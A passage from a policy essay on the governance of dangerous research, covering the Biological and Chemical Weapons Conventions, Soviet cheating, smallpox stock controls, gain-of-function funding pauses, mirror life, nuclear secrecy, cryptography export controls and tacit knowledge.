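Most disputes have been about defensive research, which the words "prophylactic" and "protective" allow. To test a mask, vaccine or detector, a defender has to know what an attack would look like. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his directive confined American work to defence but still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where necessary to determine what defences the country needed.

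In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed how far defensive research could go. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had run it with harmless bacteria. A second Pentagon agency had planned to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine.

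American officials said all three projects were protective. Critics replied that a bomblet is illegal whoever builds it, because the second paragraph of Article I bans weapons and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and has no exception for defence. The government could answer that it designed its copy for a test, not for hostile use. That argument is reasonable, but any state caught with a bomblet could make it.

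Nobody has authority to settle such arguments. A party can ask for a consultation or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The parties met that September without reaching agreement, and when Russia then asked the Council for an investigation, only China voted with it. The evidence was poor, but a permanent member would veto an investigation of itself even if the complaint were well founded.

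### Why nobody can count germs

For living material, the IAEA's accounting equation would need another term, growth, which the owner controls.

A bacterium that divides every half hour doubles 20 times in ten hours. Since 2^20 is about a million, a milligram could become a kilogram overnight with enough nutrients. Real cultures take longer because they slow down as they run short of food, but a thief still needs only a speck, which is too little for any laboratory scale to detect, and can leave the recorded stock intact. Anthrax therefore can't have a significant quantity comparable to 8 kg of plutonium, because any amount that can start a new culture is enough.

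Even a perfect inventory of every laboratory would leave out nature. Anthrax spores survive for decades in soil where infected cattle died, and wild rodents carry plague on several continents. A state that wants a sample can collect one. (Smallpox is an exception, since it no longer circulates.)

A state can also destroy the evidence quickly. Heat or disinfectant kills most cultures within hours, and a state that keeps one vial can regrow the rest later. It therefore doesn't need a stockpile in peacetime, only a seed culture and a factory. Uranium particles, by contrast, lingered for years at the Iranian sites. Inspectors can sometimes find fragments of a pathogen's DNA after a clean-up, but if the pathogen is common and the building is also used for public health work, the DNA proves little.

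Equipment offers slightly more evidence of a weapons programme. Fermenters and freeze-dryers are ordinary tools for making vaccines, enzymes and food, and NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. But unusual quantities of ordinary supplies can still reveal a weapons programme. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which used perhaps 200 kg a year, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after months of questions about the missing medium, it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. A kind of material accountancy worked for biology in this case, but it relied on suppliers' records and on inspectors with extraordinary powers, and Iraq could have evaded it by buying from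 more suppliers.

### Two decades of Soviet cheating

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text, while it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973, the year after it signed, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, which came to employ around 30,000 people. Estimates for the whole programme, including military and agricultural institutes, run to 60,000 or more. Its scientists altered plague and anthrax to resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a ten-month wartime campaign.

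The first public sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several eminent Western scientists found this believable. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could not visit and interview the victims' families until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

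Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year, about twenty years after the signing, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop.

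The Soviet breach is the best available test of a research and development ban without inspectors, and the ban failed badly. Some allowance is due for what the Soviet leaders believed. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found the old weapons plants derelict. If he was right about his colleagues, the lack of inspection both hid the Soviet breach and helped its managers justify it.

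The treaty did better elsewhere. Guthrie argues that biological weapons spread less than many commentators had feared, and that the BWC was a major reason. That is plausible but hard to prove, because germs can infect the attacker's own troops, which makes them awkward weapons with or without a treaty. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Since 2021 the US government has stated flatly that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Russia agreed in 1992 to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its military laboratories to outsiders.

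### Experts, a draft and a refusal

The parties first tried to make up for the lack of inspectors with voluntary reports, which they introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each government is supposed to declare its high-security laboratories, its defensive research, any unusual outbreaks and any weapons programmes it has had since 1946. Nobody checks the reports, and many governments never send any. NTI counts only 48 reports for 2016, although the treaty had well over 170 parties.

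In 1991 the parties also asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. Over four meetings in 1992 and 1993, the experts assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific journals and monitoring exports to interviewing staff, taking samples and posting inspectors permanently at a plant. They concluded that no measure would be enough alone, but that combinations could help distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. For example, an unexpected fermenter is weak evidence until inspectors compare it with the plant's purchase records, its staff list and the product it claims to sell.

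Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. States would have had to declare their defensive programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these, asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong, and investigated accusations.

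During the talks, Russia pressed for lists of agents and threshold quantities. These would have given inspectors something definite to check, but many Western delegations feared that they would undermine the general purpose criterion, because a state could claim that any unlisted agent, or any quantity below the threshold, was legal. Thresholds also make little sense for biological agents, because a culture below the limit can grow past it overnight.

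On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He gave these reasons:

- The protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. Too many sites around the world could be relevant, and a cheat would simply work somewhere undeclared.
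- Visits and declarations could expose American defensive research and so show an attacker where the defences were weak.
- Inspectors could learn the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.
- The protocol could weaken existing export controls, which some countries wanted to use the talks to dismantle.

The first objection was largely right about detection, but it relied on a standard that few of the draft's supporters claimed it would meet. They hoped it would force a cheating government to avoid its best facilities or keep a false story consistent for years, making a programme like Biopreparat slower and riskier. The objection about defensive research carried more weight with the Pentagon. It looks different in light of newspaper reports six weeks later, because the United States had secret projects that it would have been uncomfortable declaring. American drug companies had also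 lobbied against intrusive visits. Washington was probably not entirely alone, since several other governments had reservations about the text and were content to let the Americans take the blame.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties' review conference broke up. Verification then stayed off the agenda for 21 years.

### The working group since 2022

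In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but its December session that year closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would leave verification to another group, also working by consensus, so it would not produce any inspectors even if it were adopted in full. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, ways to investigate accusations and perhaps a permanent organisation, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. It would also have to protect national security and commercial secrets, the two concerns over which the last attempt at verification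 failed. In the meantime, the draft would enlarge the treaty's secretariat from four people to seven.

The latest session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 percent of the text, including almost all the paragraphs on what the verification talks should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These agreements are provisional and lapse if the whole report fails. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in earlier sessions. The group adopted only a procedural report.

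Much of the remaining dispute is about trade. Some importing countries want a way to challenge export refusals, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves which shipments might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) called these questions "deeply contested" and doubted whether the group would finish on time. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

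### How the chemical treaty rations research

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines weapons by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Like the BWC, the CWC bans development but does not list research among the prohibited activities.

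Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate. The OPCW has about 500 staff and visits more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. The treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may make or keep these only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and only in limited amounts.

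| Who makes or holds Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | OPCW checks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | National declarations |
| One approved "small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne, in reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each | Declaration and inspection |
| One other site for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
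| Other approved sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year each | None |

These rules restrict research by limiting how much material it can use. A chemist may study how sarin attacks the nervous system, but only with small amounts. Limiting quantity works because chemicals do not reproduce, so a stock of VX cannot grow on its own. The limits are low by military standards, since the parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them, but a hundred grams of VX still contains thousands of lethal doses. A laboratory that makes less than this for medical research does not have to report it to the OPCW.

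The quantity limits therefore constrain an army much more than discovery. A team could find a new nerve agent with a few grams, and the schedules would not cover it until the parties learned of it and added it. This happened with the Novichok agents, which Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed the work in 1992, but the parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after would-be assassins had used one in Salisbury, England. Inspectors use the schedules to decide what to look for, but the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals, so Novichoks were illegal as weapons even before they were listed.

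Defining a ban by purpose can also create a loophole. The treaty permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, killing more than 120 of the hostages. Governments argued for almost two decades over whether the law enforcement exception covered such gases. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that it did not cover spraying them.

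### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover declared sites. For other sites, the CWC provides for challenge inspections, a stronger power on paper than anything the IAEA normally has. Any party can demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

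The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. After they land, it has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and 108 hours to let them in. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles. Inside, the government may cover sensitive equipment or turn off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is hiding nothing illegal. The delay could give a government time to remove evidence, though chemical residues are harder to remove than bacteria.

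No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser has to name the right building, possibly exposing an intelligence source, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to have been cleared. The accused may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain instead asked the OPCW to help identify the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance but did not establish which laboratory had made it.

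Syria shows the same limits. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed or destroyed under OPCW supervision. But it had not declared everything. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that no schedule lists, so only the general purpose criterion made it a chemical weapon. For years, OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration that they could not resolve. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than a hundred sites connected with the programme, several times the number declared.

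### What inspectors changed

The clearest gain was the destruction of known stocks. OPCW inspectors watched declared chemical weapons being destroyed in incinerators and neutralisation plants until the United States eliminated the last of them in July 2023. Russia and the United States had already decided to give up most of these weapons, but inspection let each do so without trusting the other. No outside inspectors monitored the Soviet Union's disposal of biological agents in the 1970s, and it kept its weapons programme.

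Inspectors have also made some lies harder to maintain. The OPCW could identify the poison in Salisbury and match sarin from a Syrian crater to the government's stock. In Sverdlovsk, where nobody had a right to investigate, the story blaming bad meat lasted thirteen years.

They have been much less useful for finding secret research. A defector exposed Biopreparat, a dissident exposed the Novichok programme, and the full extent of Syria's work began to emerge only when its government fell. Libya joined the CWC in 2004, but its new authorities found undeclared mustard gas after Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. In each of the chemical cases, the treaty had inspectors or soon would, and they mainly examined what the government had chosen to declare.

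Visits might still have hampered the Soviet programme. When American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, guided by what Pasechnik had told them, they saw chambers for testing aerosols and far more capacity than the sites' stated purposes required. Their hosts denied everything, and the visitors left suspicious but without proof. Regular visits from 1975 would have forced the Soviet government to disguise or relocate many of its largest and most expensive facilities, such as the production halls at Stepnogorsk, though a few dozen scientists altering bacteria in an ordinary institute would have had much less to hide.

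## Control through samples, funding and secrecy

Governments and scientists have also tried to stop dangerous research without inspecting anyone, by withholding what the work requires: samples of a virus, money for experiments, and information about bombs and codes.

### A virus in two freezers

The World Health Organization (WHO) led the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox in 1977. After that, the virus survived only in laboratories, so whoever held the samples could decide who studied it. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres. By 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Moscow.

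WHO's member states, which meet as the World Health Assembly, meant to destroy both collections. Tucker and Okutani, in *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science*, recount that the Assembly chose a date in June 1999 but then postponed it, because defectors had described Soviet smallpox weapons and governments wanted better drugs and vaccines. In the meantime, scientists could work with the live virus "only with the agreement and under the control of WHO". Approval works roughly like this:

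1. A team proposes a project, which it must carry out in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites.
2. A scientific subcommittee reviews the proposal. The full advisory committee, whose members come from every WHO region, also assesses the work.
3. WHO's staff give or refuse permission. In 2018 they approved ten continuing projects.
4. The committee reports to the Assembly every year, and a WHO team inspects both sites every two years. These visits follow a laboratory safety standard, so they are a poor way to find secret experiments.

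WHO is probably the only international body that approves or refuses individual dangerous experiments in peacetime, and it has sometimes refused. Its committee turned down three American proposals in 2014 and 2015, according to *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), a brief from the Third World Network, which campaigns to destroy the virus. GMWatch's *Protest against the development of GM smallpox to the World Health Organisation* reported that WHO's director general had earlier overruled the committee and blocked a plan to put smallpox genes into related viruses.

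WHO's controls on smallpox research have little legal force of their own. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly make binding regulations on a few subjects, such as quarantine, but the Assembly governs smallpox research through resolutions, which do not bind members. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) explains that governments are meant to write the rules on smallpox DNA into their own guidelines or laws. Criminal penalties come from national law. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to make or possess the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

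Russia's conduct showed how little WHO could do about a breach. In 1994 the Russian government secretly moved its smallpox collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, and told WHO afterwards. This broke WHO's rules, but Russia faced no consequences. In 1992 a senior defector had told the CIA that the Soviet Union, one of the two official guardians of the virus, had produced smallpox by the tonne as a weapon, which apparently made it the main offender.

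The count of two sites was also wrong. In 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 old vials in storage, and six contained live smallpox virus. Nobody seems to have hidden them. WHO representatives watched staff destroy them.

The committee was supposed to oversee a short programme that would end by 2002. Donald Henderson, who had directed the eradication campaign, told Tucker and Okutani that the US government saw scientific review as a way to put off destruction indefinitely. The People's Health Movement, an activist network, complained that the committee kept extending projects in areas where it had already concluded that nobody needed the virus. In 2018 most committee members thought researchers still needed the virus to develop antiviral drugs, but not further vaccines. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according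 to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The critics have a point, but the research did produce the first drug for treating smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018. WHO has been better at limiting where and how people work with the virus than at ending the work.

### From freezers to order forms

Controlling samples works only if nobody can make new ones. In 2015 a WHO advisory group concluded that technology for making viruses from synthetic DNA made the return of smallpox more likely. In 2016 WHO's committee learned that a team had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The team published its work in January 2018.

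The horsepox researchers hoped to develop a safer vaccine, and argued that they had only confirmed what experts already believed was possible. Critics replied that good vaccines already existed and that publishing the work would make it easier to repeat. The critics seem right about the balance of benefits and risks, although experts had expected the result for years. Building a virus from its genetic sequence can also be useful in an emergency. WHO's committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory had rebuilt the Covid-19 virus from its shared sequence before the laboratory's country had reported a case.

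WHO has had rules on smallpox DNA since 1994 and updated them in January 2016 to take account of advances in making DNA artificially. The rules forbid anyone to try to produce live smallpox virus from DNA, and no laboratory outside the two sites may hold more than 20 percent of the genome. But DNA fragments are much harder to track than frozen stocks of the virus, and researchers have disputed what the rules cover. The South-North Development Monitor reported that Sandia National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, put synthetic smallpox genes into other organisms and claimed that it did not need WHO's approval.

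The main practical response is to check orders for synthetic DNA. Most laboratories buy it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. A group of large suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government went further, with a framework that set requirements on where federally funded scientists could get synthetic DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

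Screening DNA orders restores some control over a material, since manufacturers can refuse to sell it. It works much less well than controlling plutonium because companies in many countries have no legal duty to screen, a list of known dangers can miss a new one, and laboratories can buy machines to make their own DNA.

### Pauses in biology

Biologists have also stopped work voluntarily, and governments have stopped paying for it.

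| Period | Who decided | What they paused | Whom the pause did not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Leading molecular biologists | Some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | Secret military programmes |
| 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Anyone who had not agreed to it |
| 2014–17 | The US government | New federal grants for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous | Researchers with private or foreign money |
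| Since 2025 | The US government | Federal funding for a much wider class of dangerous experiments | Institutions without federal funding |

The first pause began with an open letter in July 1974. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

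Civilian laboratories seem to have observed the pause, although nobody could have punished them for ignoring it. The pause was easy to observe because few laboratories had mastered the technique, the leading scientists knew one another, and they expected to start again soon. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Biopreparat was then starting to apply the new genetics to weapons.

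The pause on bird flu experiments came too late to stop the ones that had caused the alarm. By late 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the key details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both teams published in full in 2012. Influenza researchers had announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 but kept it going for a year while governments reviewed their rules.

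The Dutch government also used export controls. It told Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. Fouchier argued that his work was basic research, which export controls exempt, but he applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside without settling the main question. Whether he needed a licence depended on whether his work counted as "basic", which was unclear because he was studying how a virus spreads but also had the practical aim of preparing for a pandemic.

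### What Washington will pay for

In October 2014, after several safety incidents in federal laboratories, including the discovery of the smallpox vials, the US government stopped awarding new grants for some "gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The government also asked scientists who already had grants to pause that work voluntarily. The pause initially affected about twenty NIH projects, and NIH later let about half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a review process for proposals of this kind.

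The scope of the pause depended on how officials interpreted it. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan, China, through an American non-profit, the EcoHealth Alliance. NIH told the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original, but it knew only what the group reported. In 2021 NIH said the group had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed.

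On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, with a permanent policy to follow within months. The deadlines passed without a policy, and Reason (2025) criticized the delay that September. Officials released the policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

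The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. Research counts as "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. The policy bars agencies from funding such research. If a project only might lead to one of the outcomes, an independent panel must review it and conclude that it does not meet the definition before an agency can fund it.

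This test differs from the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, which depends on the research's purpose. A scientist who makes a virus more contagious to design a vaccine has a peaceful purpose and probably complies with the treaty, but could still lose federal funding. The new test replaces judging a government's intentions with predicting an experiment's results, which can be just as hard.

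An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also confirm that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to a fraud claim if they lie about complying. But the scientist proposing the work is the first to judge whether it is dangerous. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists judge not to be dangerous.

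Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous research that someone else funds, but the policy only "strongly encourage[s]" them to prevent it. A private company with no federal grants can continue such research, but risks becoming ineligible for grants later. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take further legislation. The policy exempts research done entirely on computers, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a threat.

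American research funding gives the US government some influence abroad. The policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires laboratories elsewhere to meet American standards. Foreign laboratories could improve their safety to keep their grants. But the US government could also learn less about work in the countries that worry it most.

### Bacteria that nobody can make yet

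The newest campaign for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which no one has made. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to detect it too. Several of the scientists had hoped to build such organisms but changed their minds while studying the risks.

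WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away. But researchers can already make large mirror-image proteins, and earlier this year a University of Minnesota team assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. Much of the case against mirror bacteria is extrapolation, and the most direct way to test it would be to create them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments must act before that happens, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

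Support for restricting mirror life has grown quickly but has produced few rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while the main British research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urges governments to agree on safeguards well before anyone can make mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed an international code of conduct for scientists and funders as a step towards government action. The American policy of July 2026 goes furthest, barring federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* pointed out this October that no binding global ban exists and that many existing restrictions do not cover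 private funding.

Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with most research, because almost nobody would lose much. Their main suggested use is making mirror-image molecules for medicine, and chemists may be able to make enough of those without living cells. No company depends on mirror bacteria, and no army is known to have them.

Scientists disagree about how far research leading towards mirror organisms should go. Some want to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Others are reluctant to give up a tool that might produce useful drugs. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of professionals who would conduct or regulate such work. Only 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31 percent opposed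 a ban and 42 percent were unsure. However, 80 percent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

Restricting only the finished mirror bacterium would leave useful chemistry alone but give very little warning. Restricting work from the mirror ribosome onward would be safer, but it would also restrict more useful chemistry. Since people expect to gain so little from mirror bacteria, the earlier restriction seems justified unless the drugs a mirror ribosome could produce turn out to be impossible to make another way.

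### Secret from birth

Governments can also try to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covers information on how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them. People call this information "born secret" because, unlike other government secrets, it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. This applies even to the ideas of a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

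The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with help from spies who had worked on the American project. The act also cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons information, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

The law has also never had a full test in court. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but that September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government can forbid people to publish their own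 ideas about weapons.

American officials had known for more than a decade that secrecy might not protect a simple bomb design. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a working nuclear weapon using only public information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Three physicists took part in total, usually no more than about two at a time.

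The physicists worked in the library and did calculations. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons specialists worked out and reported what would have happened. They chose the more difficult of the two basic bomb types because the easier one seemed too simple to impress anyone. They finished in 1967, and the laboratory judged that their design would probably have worked. The born-secret rule made the design classified as soon as they wrote it down.

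The experiment is good evidence that a few capable people can design a bomb without access to secrets. It shows much less about whether they could build one, because the physicists never handled plutonium or machined a part, and their imaginary experiments always went smoothly because experts ran them. A real team would have spent much of its time on tests that failed for reasons nobody understood.

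### Codes escape

Cryptography, the science of codes, needs no scarce material like plutonium that governments could restrict to slow research. The US government began treating it as a munition in 1954, so exporting a code system required a licence. Few people outside government did serious work on codes at the time.

In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. British intelligence had discovered the basic idea several years earlier and kept it secret until 1997. The idea did not leak, but keeping it secret achieved very little because outsiders discovered it on their own.

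An employee of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, warned researchers in 1977 that publishing their work on encryption could break the export rules, but most published anyway. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers.

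Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules. He wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code, the instructions that programmers write. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, so he sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

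These controls had some effect, though people often describe them as a complete failure. In the 1990s American companies had to sell deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and many ordinary users went without strong protection for years. The controls delayed products far more than research. They collapsed because banks and internet companies needed strong encryption, and because a published method was close to being the finished product. Readers of Zimmermann's book needed only a computer to use what it described, whereas readers of Morland's article still needed plutonium. Similar doubts apply to proposals for keeping AI training methods secret.

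### What the papers leave out

Published knowledge is probably not enough to make dangerous weapons, or many more groups would have made them. Sociologists of science argue that part of what is missing is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser.

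Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed American designers, who said that new colleagues needed years of practice before anyone trusted their judgement. They also noted that the Soviet Union took years to build a bomb despite having stolen a detailed design. This delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soviet scientists also had to wait for plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped working and retired, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

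In the 2000s, the United States found that it could no longer make a weapon material code-named Fogbank. The original factory had closed, few of its workers remained, and the records were incomplete. Engineers followed the old process and got the wrong result. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the first manufacturers had not known.

Biology may depend even more on practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, found that written instructions often failed when a programme moved to a new site. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk received documents and experienced staff from an existing military plant but still needed years to get production working. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the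 early 1990s and injured nobody with them. It later killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon, but far fewer than it intended.

One objection is that skill can be rebuilt and matters less as tools improve. Laboratory kits and automated equipment now do work that once took years of training. The nuclear scholar Scott Kemp found that small teams in several countries had developed working centrifuges fairly quickly with little outside help. Haste and poor management also contributed to Aum's failures, and a better-run group might avoid both. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore seems to delay projects by an amount that varies a lot by task. It held back the people trying to produce anthrax much more than the physicists designing a bomb on paper.

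A government may delay a new programme by years if it keeps experienced specialists, such as the German engineers who went to Baghdad, from helping, but it gains little by keeping secret a paper that others could soon write.

### Levers that cross borders

Nearly all these controls were national. Born secrecy, the cryptography rules and the funding pauses were American law or policy, and other countries could ignore them. The voluntary pauses spread between countries more easily because scientists belong to international professions, but no authority enforced them.

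Governments have occasionally coordinated to keep research secret. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, which had been fairly open. The secrecy held for more than a decade, until Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1975. He had also learned which companies supplied the parts.

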